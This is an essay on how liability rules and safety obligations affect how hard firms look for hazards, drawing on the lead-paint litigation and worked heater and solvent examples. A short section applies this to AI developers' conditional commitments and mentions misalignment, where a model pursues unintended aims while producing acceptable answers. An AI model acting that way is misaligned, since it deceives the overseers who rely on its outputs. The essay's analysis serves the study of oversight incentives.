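# How liability and safety obligations affect how hard firms look for hazards, and what this implies for AI developers

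## Why a firm may prefer not to know

Firms learn about the dangers of their products partly by choice. A manufacturer can commission toxicity tests, follow up complaints and read the medical journals, or do less of each. Scholars in law and economics treat how much to investigate as an unusual business decision, because a discovery may oblige the firm to warn customers, recall products, stop production or pay compensation. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring duties, blame or expense. Whether it benefits a firm depends heavily on the legal rules, and some rules meant to protect the public make it more attractive.

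### The lead-paint litigation

A paint maker around 1910 whose best-selling paint contains white lead could have its chemists study how soon the paint on a nursery wall turns to dust and how much of that dust a small child swallows. Reassuring results would change little, since the paint already sells, but bad results might end a profitable line and would leave a written report for a later plaintiff to find. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) opens with a real company in roughly this position, Sherwin-Williams, and with the question of whether paint makers researched the risks of lead well enough before selling lead paint.

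The California Court of Appeal recounts the history in a later insurance ruling, *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2022). Santa Clara County sued a group of former lead-paint manufacturers in 2000, and other Californian cities and counties joined the suit. After a trial in 2013, the court ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for clearing lead hazards from homes. ConAgra had never been in the lead-paint business but had inherited the liabilities of a paint maker, W.P. Fuller & Co., through a chain of mergers.

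The plaintiffs had to prove that each company promoted lead paint for interiors while actually knowing of the hazard. Constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, would not have been enough. Poggi and Strulovici blur this point when they summarise the court's argument as "knew or should have known". (They also report a court sentence in 2019, which was actually a settlement.) The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to run a test, because only a "should have known" standard penalises a company for failing to look.

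*The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a California Court of Appeal decision, lists the evidence plaintiffs used to prove, a century later, that paint manufacturers had known about the hazards of lead paint. In 1900 Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine called white lead a "deadly cumulative poison" and noted that it tended to crumble from the surface. In 1910 a lawyer for nearly all the country's paint manufacturers attended a congressional hearing on labelling white lead as poison. In 1914 an official of the manufacturers' association published a speech on the danger of lead dust in rooms. The judges inferred that the industry's leaders must have known what was common knowledge in the industry. On that reasoning, a company can't plead ignorance of facts known throughout its trade, but it might well be able to if only its own laboratory could have found them.

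The appeal court removed homes built after 1950 from the order, which cut the sum to $409 million, and in July 2019 the three companies settled for $305 million, or about $101.7 million each. They admitted no wrongdoing, as Schneyer (2019) reported for Reuters. According to Thompson (2019), in *Lead paint suppliers to pay $305 million to settle California lawsuit*, Sherwin-Williams called the ruling behind the settlement an "aberration" and said that similar suits in seven other states had failed or been voluntarily dismissed. So the case is more useful for understanding how knowledge can cost a manufacturer money than for judging how often it does, for which it is a poor guide.

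ConAgra's insurance is the clearest example. California law bars insurers from covering losses that the insured caused by a wilful act, but lets them cover losses from negligence, even gross negligence and recklessness. When ConAgra tried to recover its payment from its insurers, the California Court of Appeal held that the findings of actual knowledge established a wilful act. The company therefore lost cover that it would have kept if it had caused the same damage through carelessness. Trial courts in Ohio and New York disagreed in cases over Sherwin-Williams's and NL's policies. They held that knowing of a danger is not the same as expecting or intending the injury, although the Ohio insurers won on a different ground.

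### When information cannot hurt, and when it can

This runs against a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off on average. Suppose a homeowner who lives alone is painting her own house. Lead paint is worth $1,000 more to her than the substitute, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is hazardous, in which case it will do her $4,000 of damage. Without a test, she uses the lead paint, because her expected gain is $200 ($1,000 minus 20% of $4,000). With a free and accurate test, she uses it only if it is safe, which she thinks is 80% likely, so her expected gain rises to $800. The test is worth $600 to her. If the possible damage were only $500, she would use lead paint whatever the test showed, and the test would be worth nothing. Its value cannot be negative, because she can always ignore the result.

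The general argument is just as short. Write *a* for the act she chooses, *s* for the true state of the world, *u*(*a*, *s*) for her payoff, and *m* for the result of the test. Then

max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) ) ≤ E( max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *m* ) ).

The left side is the highest average payoff she can get without the test. The right side is her average payoff if she picks the best act after each possible result. She could ignore the result and do what she would have done without the test, which would earn her the left side, so the right side is at least as large.

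The argument holds only if the homeowner's payoff depends on what she does and how the world is, and not separately on what she knows. A firm's payoff often does depend on what it knows. Suppose a company sells the same paint for a profit of $1,000, and the law requires it to withdraw any paint it knows to be hazardous. If hazardous paint is sold, the $4,000 of damage falls on customers, who cannot recover it from the company. Without a test, the company earns $1,000 for certain. With a free test, there is a 20% chance that it must withdraw the paint and earn nothing, so its expected profit falls to $800, and it would pay up to $200 to avoid the test. For society as a whole, counting the profit as the paint's only benefit, the calculation is the same as the homeowner's, and the test is worth $600.

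After a bad test, the company can still sell the paint, but no longer lawfully, so it cannot ignore the result and get the same payoff as before.

Courts, regulators, buyers and insurers can all react to a firm's knowledge in this way, as courts did with ConAgra. Regulators do it when they attach duties to findings. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires a written report of any animal test that suggests a significant risk to human subjects. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) notes several such duties, including this one. Buyers may hear bad news and buy less. Insurers may sort their customers by known risk, and *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) concludes that once insurance is available, information can have negative value to the person who might cause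 the harm. A firm can also create this problem for itself by publicly promising to act on a certain kind of result. These reactions vary in strength. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, for instance, a duty to tell buyers reduces a firm's gain from testing but leaves it above zero.

### Search effort, care and liability

*Search effort* is how much a firm spends on finding out whether its product is hazardous, and it determines the chance of detecting a hazard that exists. A paint maker that follows a hundred painted nurseries for five years will detect hazards that it would miss by studying one wall for a week. Regulators require some search, but their rules are crude. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. The firm decides how much to search beyond such minimums.

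*Care* is money or effort spent on making the product less dangerous, such as using less lead in the pigment. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes care as *x* and the probability of an accident as *p*(*x*), which falls as care increases. If an accident does damage *h*, he takes the best level of care to be the one that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. *Harm*, or *H*, is the expected loss to everyone if a firm releases a hazardous product without fixing it. For lead paint, it includes the children's injuries and the cost of stripping the walls, whoever pays.

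Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A company that uses explosives, for example, pays for its neighbour's cracked walls even if it made no mistake. Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if its care fell below a required standard, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian pays if she was speeding and otherwise does not. In Shavell's basic model, both rules lead to the best level of care if the courts set the standard correctly. The rules have different effects on precautions that a court cannot easily observe or assess, and Shavell's example is how often a driver checks her rear-view mirror. Negligence does not control this properly because no court can include it in the standard. Strict liability does, because the driver pays for the accident however careful she was. Much of a firm's effort to find hazards is also hard for a court to observe or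 assess.

A *trigger* is a rule or promise that requires a firm to act if it makes a given finding. In the example above, the duty to withdraw paint known to be hazardous is a trigger. So is a manufacturer's own guarantee to recall any batch that fails a lead test.

The *private value of information* is the firm's average gain from knowing the risk before it acts, and the *social value of information* is the average gain to everyone together. In the paint company's case they were minus $200 and plus $600. Polinsky and Shavell split the social value into two parts, both positive. Suppose a tin of paint costs $4 to make and does either no damage or $6 of damage, with equal chances. If nobody knows which, the average cost to society is $7 a tin, and only people who value the tin at $7 or more should have it. If the paint is found to be harmless, the cost is only $4, so people who value it at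 between $4 and $7 should have it too, and they gain. If it is found to be harmful, the cost is $10, so people who value it at between $7 and $10 should go without, and they avoid a loss. A firm that thinks only of its exposure to bad news will overlook both gains except where they affect its own profits.

### Looking, telling and acting

People arguing about corporate ignorance often treat three decisions as one: whether to look for a hazard, whether to disclose it, and whether to act on it. The California Court of Appeal's account of the lead-paint record includes all three. NL looked, at least by keeping up with the medical literature on lead poisoning. The head of the Lead Industries Association, a trade body, discouraged disclosure in 1937 by asking people at its conference on lead poisoning not to discuss what they had learned there, for fear of bad publicity. As for acting, NL was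 still advising consumers in 1950 to use lead paint indoors, and Sherwin-Williams had removed the last lead from its residential paints by the end of 1972.

A rule aimed at one of these decisions can affect another. Requiring firms to publish their test results makes the tests they run more useful to buyers but gives firms less reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell's paper centres on this tension. Firms can also act without testing first. A paint maker, for example, can switch to a lead-free pigment as a precaution without studying the old one.

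A firm that can test in private, advertise the good results and hide the bad ones has little reason to stay ignorant. Ignorance becomes the better choice when bad results are likely to get out, for example because a court orders the firm to hand over its files or an employee talks. Polinsky and Shavell account for this in their model by assuming that the state can at least sometimes determine whether a firm has the information it must disclose. Poggi and Strulovici suggest that regulators could instead judge how thoroughly a firm investigated, which may be easier than guessing what it privately knew.

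### Where the economics came from

The economic analysis of accident law began with largely informal work by legal scholars, notably Calabresi (1970) and Posner (1972), which economists then turned into formal models. Those models at first dealt with care. Meanwhile, other scholars were studying information. Kronman (1978) asked whether people who work to acquire information need the reward of keeping it to themselves. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) formally modeled acquiring and disclosing information together, for the case where acquiring it costs nothing, and Farrell (1986) examined the incentive to acquire it. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, joined the two lines of work by asking how liability rules affect a person's incentive to find out how dangerous an activity is.

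### Why the question arises for AI

Some AI developers have made *conditional commitments*, which are promises to take a specified step, such as delaying a release or adding expensive safeguards, if a specified kind of evidence appears. Some of the relevant evidence could concern *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A model's answers may not show whether it is misaligned, since a process the developer would reject can still produce acceptable answers. *Interpretability* might help, because its methods examine a model's internal activity, and not only its outputs, to learn what the model represents and computes. The developer writes the trigger for its own commitment and also largely decides how hard to search for the evidence, through the researchers it hires, the computing time it gives them and the models it lets them examine.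 The paint makers' judges could cite a public hearing and a published speech to conclude that the companies must have known. When a developer keeps its model's internals private, an outsider may have no comparable evidence.

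## A working model of how hard to look

In the paint example, a company would pay up to $200 to avoid a free test that was worth $600 to society. The example assumed that the company bore none of the damage, that its test never made mistakes, and that nobody else could discover the hazard. None of these assumptions holds for most firms. This section uses a small model to work out how much each one matters. The model is illustrative and has not been published, although it resembles several that have, and its numbers don't describe any real firm.

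### What detection is worth

Suppose a company that makes electric heaters does not know whether the thermostat has a fault that starts fires. The fault exists with probability *p*. The company chooses how hard to look, and *q* is the chance that it finds the fault if there is one. Searching costs *c*(*q*), which is zero if the company does not look and rises faster as *q* approaches 1, because the company runs the cheapest and most revealing tests first.

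If the company finds the fault, a trigger obliges it to recall the heaters. The recall costs *K*, the *obligation cost*, and prevents all of the harm, *H*. If the company misses the fault, it keeps selling the heaters and the fires happen. It then expects to bear a fraction λ (lambda) of the harm, its *borne share*, either by paying for it or by suffering it directly.

The borne share, λ, is often below 1 because some victims cannot prove what started the fire, the company may not have enough money to pay them all, and under negligence it may owe nothing if it took the required care. In Poggi and Strulovici's model, the law caps the company's liability at an amount below the damage, so λ is at most the cap divided by the damage. Lost reputation raises λ, because the company suffers that loss itself.

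The company's expected cost is

*p*( *qK* + (1 − *q*)λ*H* ) + *c*(*q*).

A slightly higher *q* makes it slightly more likely that a fault will cost the company *K* and less likely that it will cost λ*H*. The company should keep searching harder until the last bit of detection costs as much as it saves, which happens when

*p*(λ*H* − *K*) = *c*′(*q*),

where *c*′(*q*) is the cost of that last bit. Shavell's model of care works the same way, with the firm adding precautions until another dollar spent on them saves only a dollar of expected damage. Society's calculation differs in one respect. A missed fault costs everyone together *H*, not λ*H*, so the best level of search for society satisfies

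*p*(*H* − *K*) = *c*′(*q*).

The model treats *K* as a real resource cost, meaning that society loses whatever the company loses in the recall. New thermostats and installers' time are such costs, but a fine is not, because the money goes to someone else.

The left side of each equation is the value of a unit of detection, meaning the gain, before search costs, from raising the chance of finding a fault from zero to one. If *p* = 0.1, *H* = 1000 and *K* = 300, with all sums in thousands of dollars, a unit of detection is worth 0.1 × (1000 − 300) = 70 to society. It is worth 0.1 × (600 − 300) = 30 to a company with a borne share of 0.6, and 0.1 × (200 − 300) = −10 to a company with a borne share of 0.2.

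How much a company searches depends on what searching costs. If *c*(*q*) is 50*q*², for example, then *c*′(*q*) is 100*q*, and society would do best with a 70% chance of detection, which costs 24.5. The company with the borne share of 0.6 chooses a 30% chance and spends 4.5, while the company with the borne share of 0.2 spends nothing.

Subtracting the company's value from society's leaves *p*(1 − λ)*H*, which does not contain *K*. An expensive recall makes detection less valuable to both by the same amount. The difference arises because other people bear part of the harm. At λ = 1 it disappears, which agrees with Shavell's 1992 result that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about risk. *K* does, however, determine whether the company has any reason to look.

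The company has no reason to search if λ*H* is less than *K*, but society still gains from detection if *K* is less than *H*. So whenever λ*H* < *K* < *H*, the company will refuse even a free search that would benefit society. With the numbers above, this happens whenever the share the company bears, λ, is below 0.3.

Making the obligation more demanding can therefore lead a company to look less hard. Suppose a regulator adds requirements that raise the cost of a recall from 300 to 500 without preventing any more fires. For the company with the borne share of 0.6, the value of detection falls from 30 to 10. Under the cost function above, its chance of finding a fault then falls from 30% to 10%. If the recall costs 600 or more, the company stops looking.

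### Why the forced response matters

Now suppose there is no trigger, and a company that finds the fault may either recall the heaters or carry on selling them. It will choose whichever is cheaper for it. If it had not found the fault, it would have lost λ*H*. Having found it, the company loses the smaller of *K* and λ*H*. Each fault found therefore saves it

max(0, λ*H* − *K*),

which is never negative. At a borne share of 0.2, a recall would cost 300 and carrying on would cost 200, so the company carries on, and knowing about the fault has neither helped nor hurt it.

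| Borne share λ | Value of detection if the company must recall | Value of detection if it may choose | Chance of detection it chooses when *c*(*q*) = 50*q*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0.7 |

Bearing only a small share of the harm makes a company, on its own, indifferent to what it might learn about a hazard. The company becomes willing to pay to avoid learning only if it would have to act on what it found.

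The last column of the table is the same under both rules because a company will not pay for detection if it would lose from it or merely gain nothing. The trigger suppresses search only when the company has some other reason to look. Suppose the tests that reveal the fault would also show the company how to make its heaters more efficient, and that this knowledge is worth 5 more than the tests cost. With a borne share of 0.2 and no trigger, the company runs the tests. If the trigger applies and the tests are certain to reveal any fault, the company does not run them, because it expects to lose 10 on the recall and gain only 5 from efficiency after paying for the tests.

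This is not a reason to abolish the trigger, because without it the company with the low borne share would learn about the fault and go on selling the heaters, and there would be just as many fires. A trigger prevents harm when firms learn things they were not looking for. If the company learns of 30% of faults anyway, say through customers' complaints, a duty to recall is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 700 = 21 to society. A company that would not have recalled voluntarily might try to make its complaints department less attentive, but it could not easily shut out every complaint.

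The closest published model to this one is in Ben-Shahar's (2005) preliminary working paper, *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*. In it, a manufacturer has already sold some of its product when it comes across a hint of a defect. It can pay a fixed price for a perfect test, and it can choose whether to recall the product. If it would not recall even a product it knew was harmful, the test's value to it is zero rather than negative. Ben-Shahar's main example is Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which is also a case of an unsought finding. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. As Ben-Shahar notes, the trial was meant to test whether the drug prevented cancer.

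In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer searches too little even though it is strictly liable, because the public treats a recall as a confession. After a recall, every past customer who has suffered the relevant kind of injury sues and wins, including those whose injuries had some other cause. These payments add to the manufacturer's cost of a recall, but they compensate for injuries that have already happened, so they use up no new resources. *K* is therefore higher for the manufacturer than for society.

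The heater example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose the company would pay for all the harm from future sales, so that λ is 1, and a recall costs 300 as before. Without extra lawsuits, detection is worth 70 to the company and 70 to society. If a recall also brings 250 in extra claims, the company's *K* rises to 550, and detection is worth only 45 to it. If the extra claims come to 750, a recall costs 1,050, and the company would rather keep selling and pay for the fires. There are more past customers who could sue the longer the company has been selling the heaters.

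Ben-Shahar cites Bayer's 2001 recall of the cholesterol drug Baycol. Nobody had sued before the recall, but plaintiffs filed nearly 15,000 lawsuits in the year after it. This fits his account, but we cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to the recall and how much to the bad news that prompted it.

He concludes that greater liability discourages research into the safety of products already on sale, contrary to what some courts have supposed. In this model, the effect depends on how a recall changes the company's liability. Liability for harm that a recall would prevent raises λ and makes searching more worthwhile, while liability that a recall creates raises *K* and makes searching less worthwhile. Compensation for past injuries doesn't affect the decision if the company owes it whatever it does.

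Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks, and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, also finds that letting the manufacturer decide how to respond to a hazard does not protect the public enough. In her model, a manufacturer learns how risky its product is after selling it and may offer to buy it back. Even under strict liability, the manufacturer has too little incentive to offer a buyback, and the price it does offer is too low, so too many consumers keep using the product.

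A duty to disclose hazards also gives firms less reason to test, but Polinsky and Shavell (2012) conclude that the duty can still make society better off.

### False alarms

So far the company's tests have sometimes missed a fault but never reported one that was not there. Real tests make both mistakes. Suppose that when the heaters are safe, the tests nevertheless indicate a fault with probability *f*, and that the trigger applies to anything that looks like a fault. The company then carries out an unnecessary recall with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*fK*. Search with a chance of detection *q* is now worth

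*pq*(λ*H* − *K*) − (1 − *p*)*fK*

to the company before the cost of the search itself. For society the expression is the same, with *H* in place of λ*H*.

If tests find 80% of faults and give a false alarm for 5% of safe designs, the expected cost of false alarms is 0.9 × 0.05 × 300 = 13.5. With a borne share of 0.6, this cost reduces the company's gain by more than half, from 24 to 10.5, but society's by less than a quarter, from 56 to 42.5.

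Because most designs are safe, a false-alarm rate of 5% makes 36% of the alarms false. The company then gains from a free search only if its borne share is above about 0.47, compared with 0.3 if there were no false alarms. At a borne share of 0.6, the company will refuse a free search once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 9%, but society still benefits from the search until the rate reaches about 21%.

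False alarms also give the company and society different preferences about how much evidence a trigger should require. Suppose a stricter standard of evidence reduces the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% but also reduces the chance of catching a real fault from 80% to 60%. The company with the borne share of 0.6 prefers the stricter standard, which raises its gain from 10.5 to 15.3. Society does better with the looser standard, because the stricter one would reduce its gain from 42.5 to 39.3. A company that argues for stronger evidence before a recall might therefore be asking for a standard that benefits it but leaves society worse off, even if all its figures for the accuracy of the tests are correct.

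A confirmatory test can benefit both the company and society. If the company must recall only after two positive results, and the errors in the two tests are independent, it will catch 64% of faults and give false alarms for 0.25% of safe designs. Before the cost of the second test, the company gains about 18.5 and society about 44.1, both more than they would gain from acting on a single result. The company would run the second test only after an alarm, which happens one time in eight. These gains depend heavily on the errors being independent. If whatever caused a false alarm in the first test also affects the second, repeating the test costs money and removes few false alarms.

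None of this changes the forced-response result. A company that may choose its response can discount an alarm it does not trust. With a borne share of 0.2, it would put the chance that the fault is real at 64% and expect to lose 128 by continuing to sell. A recall would cost 300, so it would keep selling, and a free test would again be worth zero to it. Under the trigger, the same test would be worth −21.5.

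### Discovery by outsiders

A company that doesn't look for a fault may still hear about it from a fire investigator, a university laboratory or a journalist. Suppose outsiders discover a fault that the company has missed with probability *r*, and that this costs the company *K*′. Usually *K*′ will be higher than *K*, because by then the company has sold more heaters and the recall comes with worse publicity. The law may also impose heavier penalties. A missed fault now costs the company *rK*′ + (1 − *r*)λ*H* on average, so the value of detection is

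*p*( *rK*′ + (1 − *r*)λ*H* − *K* ).

Suppose *K*′ is 400 for the company with the borne share of 0.2, which would have paid to avoid a search. If outsiders have no chance of discovering the fault, detection is worth −10. If they are certain to discover it, detection is worth 10, because a recall now costs 300 and a recall later would cost 400. At *r* = 0.5, a missed fault costs 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 300, the same as a recall now, so the company is indifferent. When *r* is higher, the company gains from searching, despite the trigger and its low borne share.

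In general, such a company starts to gain from a free search when *r* exceeds (*K* − λ*H*)/(*K*′ − λ*H*). If *K*′ were no higher than *K*, it would never gain, however likely outsiders were to find the fault, because it could wait for them and then do what it would have had to do anyway. Outsiders therefore give the company a reason to search only if they can make acting late more expensive than acting early.

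Outside discovery can reduce a company's incentive to look. With a borne share of 0.6, a missed fault costs the company 600 if it stays hidden but only 400 if outsiders find it. Detection is worth 30 to this company if nobody else is looking and only 10 if discovery is certain, because the outsiders in effect do part of its testing.

If *K*′ is a real resource cost and outsiders find the fault before it has started any fires, the value to society of the company's own search falls from 70 when *r* is zero to 40 when *r* is 0.5, while the value to the company with the borne share of 0.2 rises from −10 to zero. The difference between the two shrinks from 80 to 40, and disappears at *r* = 1. Similarly, in Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer has less to fear from announcing a recall when more victims can identify the cause of their injuries without one.

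These calculations assume that the company's own search does not affect what outsiders learn, but a written test result can leak. Suppose there is no trigger and nobody outside the company would discover the fault. The company with the borne share of 0.2 finds it and keeps quiet. If there is a 25% chance that an employee will reveal the result, which would raise the company's total cost from 200 to 400, keeping quiet costs it 250 on average. Had it never looked, the fault would have cost it 200. Detection is therefore worth −5, even though no law requires the company to act. If the chance of a leak is above 50%, the company would prefer to recall the heaters for 300, and detection is worth −10, as it was under the trigger.

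Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that outside detection can give a seller reason to test too little or too much. The article concerns strict liability for harm that nobody could have known about until some consumers had suffered it. The seller has reason to test too little because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. It also has reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or try to fix a harmful product and make the public less likely to detect the harm.

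The heater model can also produce too much searching if being late is expensive enough. Suppose *K*′ is 900, of which 500 is fines and only 400 is a real resource cost, and outsiders discover 80% of missed faults. Detection is then worth 46 to the company with the borne share of 0.2 but only 22 to society. Much of the company's gain from finding the fault first comes from avoiding fines, which is not a saving to society.

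### What the model omits

The model assumes that the company will sell the heaters unless it finds a fault, so a search can bring only bad news or no news. In practice, a test may also clear a product that the firm would otherwise have withdrawn, and Ben-Shahar's model includes this benefit. With the heater numbers, the benefit matters to society when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.3, because a precautionary recall is then better than carrying on without a test. At *p* = 0.4, a perfect test is worth 180 to society, all of it from avoiding the recall of safe heaters. The formula *p*(*H* − *K*) would give 280, which is too high. So the model suits unlikely but serious hazards, and shouldn't be applied to a product already under strong suspicion.

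The heater model also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, so a certain loss of 30 is equivalent to a 10% chance of losing 300. Many owners and managers would prefer the certain loss. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that under strict liability this preference does not by itself make ignorance attractive, because an uninsured firm still gains from a free test by matching its care to the danger. Insurance changes this result, because a firm that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous can buy cover at an average price, but once it finds out, it pays the price for its own type, which may be much higher. Finding out is therefore a gamble that a cautious firm may prefer to avoid. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe a policy that removes the gamble by giving a rebate to firms that become informed and take the extra care a dangerous activity requires. With ordinary insurance, though,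 the heater model overstates how keen some cautious firms are to search.

The model leaves out competitors. If a recall sends customers to another manufacturer, the company counts all the lost profit as part of *K*, but some of it is the other manufacturer's gain. If 100 of the 300 is profit that moves to a rival, the cost to society is only 200. Detection is then worth 80 to society instead of 70, while its value to the company stays the same. Competition therefore widens the gap between detection's value to society and its value to the company. If the two manufacturers use the same thermostat, each may also wait for the other to pay for the tests.

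In the model the company searches only once, but most firms gather evidence in stages and can stop whenever they like. An early hint of trouble raises *p*, which widens the gap between the company's interest and society's. If a customer's complaint raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.25, the value of detection rises from 70 to 175 for society and falls from −10 to −25 for the company with the borne share of 0.2. The complaint therefore makes that company more reluctant to investigate, even though investigating is now more useful to society. By contrast, in Poggi and Strulovici's model, where the firm decides for itself whether to launch, firms that start out more suspicious of their product gather more evidence before launching it.

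Finally, the heater company has to accept the trigger it is given. A company that writes its own trigger, as an AI developer does when it makes a conditional commitment, can influence *K* by choosing what it promises to do, and *q* and *f* by choosing what counts as a finding. If it defined a finding so narrowly that few results qualified, it could search intensively and still rarely have to act.

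## How liability rules change the incentive to investigate

The heater company in the last section bore a fixed share of the harm, λ. Under negligence, a company's share depends on its conduct, and under one version of the rule it also depends on what the company knew. Under that version, a company that finds the fault and sells the heaters anyway pays for all the fires, while a company that never looked pays for none, so investigating can raise a company's λ from zero to one. Other versions of negligence do not have this effect because the court compares something else with the required standard.

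### Strict liability

Shavell's 1992 article set out the basic comparison. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise it, the potential injurer in his model is indifferent to risk, has no insurance, and does not know whether there is any danger. It decides whether to obtain information, then chooses how much care to take, and then an accident either happens or does not. Bajtelsmit and Thistle credit Kaplow (1994) with the point that information that arrives after the choice of care cannot prevent an accident.

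Suppose the heater company is in this position and has not yet sold any heaters. There is a 10% chance that the thermostat has the fault, which would cause 1,000 of harm (in thousands of dollars, as before). The company can spend 300 to fit a different thermostat that prevents all the harm, but no trigger obliges it to do so. Suppose also, for now, that the investigation is free and always accurate.

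If the company does not investigate, it can replace the thermostat for 300 or keep it and pay an average of 100 for fires, so it chooses to keep the thermostat. If it investigates, it has a one in ten chance of paying 300 and otherwise pays nothing. Its average cost falls from 100 to 30, so the information is worth 70 to the company.

The investigation is also worth 70 to society, as in the last section when λ was 1, because the company pays for both the thermostats and the fires and nobody else loses money. If the investigation costs 60, both the company and society gain from it, and if it costs 80, both lose. This assumes that the company can afford to pay for the fires.

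In his 2005 survey, Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm. It therefore doesn't need to know anything about the firm's search for hazards. A court applying negligence must also observe how much care the injurer took and calculate how much would have been best.

### Four versions of negligence

Shavell concluded in 1992 that whether negligence leads to the right amount of investigation depends on the details of the rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle analyze four versions of the rule, and the heater example shows where those versions differ.

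Under *actual-information negligence*, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care given what it knew. A company that did not investigate knew only that there was a 10% chance of a fault. Spending 300 to avoid an average loss of 100 would have been wasteful, so keeping the thermostat was reasonable, and the company owes the fire victims nothing. A company that investigated and found the fault knew that spending 300 would prevent 1,000 of harm. It would be negligent not to replace the thermostat, so it does. The information is therefore worth −30 to the company, because investigating costs it 30 on average and staying ignorant costs it nothing.

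The last section gave the same figure for a company that bore none of the harm but had to recall its heaters if it found the fault. Actual-information negligence puts a company in the same position. No statute or promise mentions a recall, but once the company knows of the fault, its duty to take reasonable care requires one. Investigating would save an average of 100 for the people whose houses would have burned and would cost the company 30, so society would still gain 70.

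The court could instead ask what care the design actually required, regardless of what the company knew. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "unconditional" negligence, but *true-risk negligence* is easier to remember. A faulty thermostat should have been replaced, so a company that kept one pays for the fires even if it didn't know about the fault. An uninformed company again expects to pay 100 and an informed one 30, so the information is worth 70.

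Shavell's *complete negligence* adds a duty to become informed. If the company did not investigate, it pays for any harm that follows, however carefully it built the heaters. If it investigated and acted on what it found, it pays nothing. The information is worth 70 under this rule too. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary of Shavell's results, complete negligence and strict liability both lead injurers to make the socially best decisions about information and care.

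Under *conditional negligence*, the court asks whether an investigation would have been worthwhile for society. If so, it applies the true-risk standard. If not, it requires only the care that would have been sensible for somebody who had not investigated. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that information never has a negative value to the injurer under this rule. Suppose investigating the thermostat costs 80, which is more than the 70 it is worth. The court then requires no replacement from anyone, including a company that investigated anyway and found the fault. Information can't hurt that company because, like the homeowner with her lead paint, it is free to ignore what it learns. But this means it could knowingly sell dangerous heaters and owe nothing. It is hard to imagine a judge accepting that result. The lead-paint plaintiffs won by proving actual knowledge, and a court that disregarded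 that knowledge would have had to reject the core of their case.

### When ignorance is no excuse for doing nothing

Under actual-information negligence, the information is worth −30 to the company because a company without it could reasonably do nothing. Doing nothing is no longer reasonable once the chance of a fault exceeds 30%, because fitting the new thermostat as a precaution then costs less than the average loss from fires. At a 40% chance of a fault, the information is worth 180 to the company, the same as to society.

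The value of the information to the company jumps at the threshold, from −87 when the chance of a fault is 29% to 207 when it is 31%. So actual-information negligence discourages companies from investigating products that are probably safe and encourages them to investigate products they strongly suspect are faulty. A customer's complaint can still make the company more reluctant to investigate, as in the last section, but a slightly more worrying complaint would remove that reluctance.

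According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, information has a negative value under this rule for an injurer that is indifferent to risk if informed injurers would spend more on care, on average, than uninformed ones. Suppose the right amount of care costs nothing for a safe product and 40 for a dangerous one, and the two are equally likely. Informed companies then spend 20 on average. If courts expect uninformed companies to spend 10, information is worth −10 to those companies. If courts expect 30, it is worth 10. Companies that don't know their risks therefore have more reason to investigate when courts require more care from them.

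The heater example contradicts Bajtelsmit and Thistle's claim that information is always worth more to the injurer than to society under negligence, including actual-information negligence. Here it is worth −30 to the company and 70 to society. Their formula subtracts the uncompensated harm that victims suffer when the injurer is informed, which is correct if an ignorant injurer would have paid the victims, as under complete negligence. Under actual-information negligence, an ignorant injurer who took reasonable care pays them nothing either, so the formula should also add the harm that information spares them. In the heater example, that harm is 100, which accounts for the difference between −30 and 70.

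### When companies investigate too much

The better-known complaint about negligence is that it leads people to find out too much. It comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1992), who asked in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* whether people buy too much legal advice before they act. For advice about the liability that a correct application of the law would impose, they found that demand is socially optimal under strict liability and excessive under negligence. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute the excess to the fact that people who meet the standard of care escape liability.

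Suppose a company's tank of solvent will leak into its neighbours' wells. The leak is equally likely to do 100 or 10 of harm, and a lining that costs 30 would prevent it completely. If nobody knows how harmful the solvent is, the average harm is 55, so it is best to line the tank. If a study shows how harmful it is, it is best to line the tank only when the harm would be 100. Society then loses 30 half the time (the lining) and 10 half the time (the damage to the wells). That averages 20 instead of 30, so the study is worth 10.

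A strictly liable company makes the same calculation. Under negligence, a company without a study lines the tank and pays 30. With a study, it lines the tank only if the harm would be 100. If the harm would be 10, leaving the tank unlined is not negligent, because the lining would cost more than the harm it prevents, and the neighbours pay for the damage to their wells. The company's average cost with the study is 15, so the study is worth 15 to it.

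The extra 5 is the average damage that the company can leave its neighbours to bear because of the study. If the study costs 12, the company buys it, even though it is worth only 10 to everyone combined.

| Rule | What the court must establish | Value to the heater company | Value to the solvent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm | 70 | 10 |
| Complete negligence | The harm, the care taken, and whether the company investigated | 70 | 15 |
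| True-risk negligence | The harm, the care taken, and the true risk | 70 | 15 |
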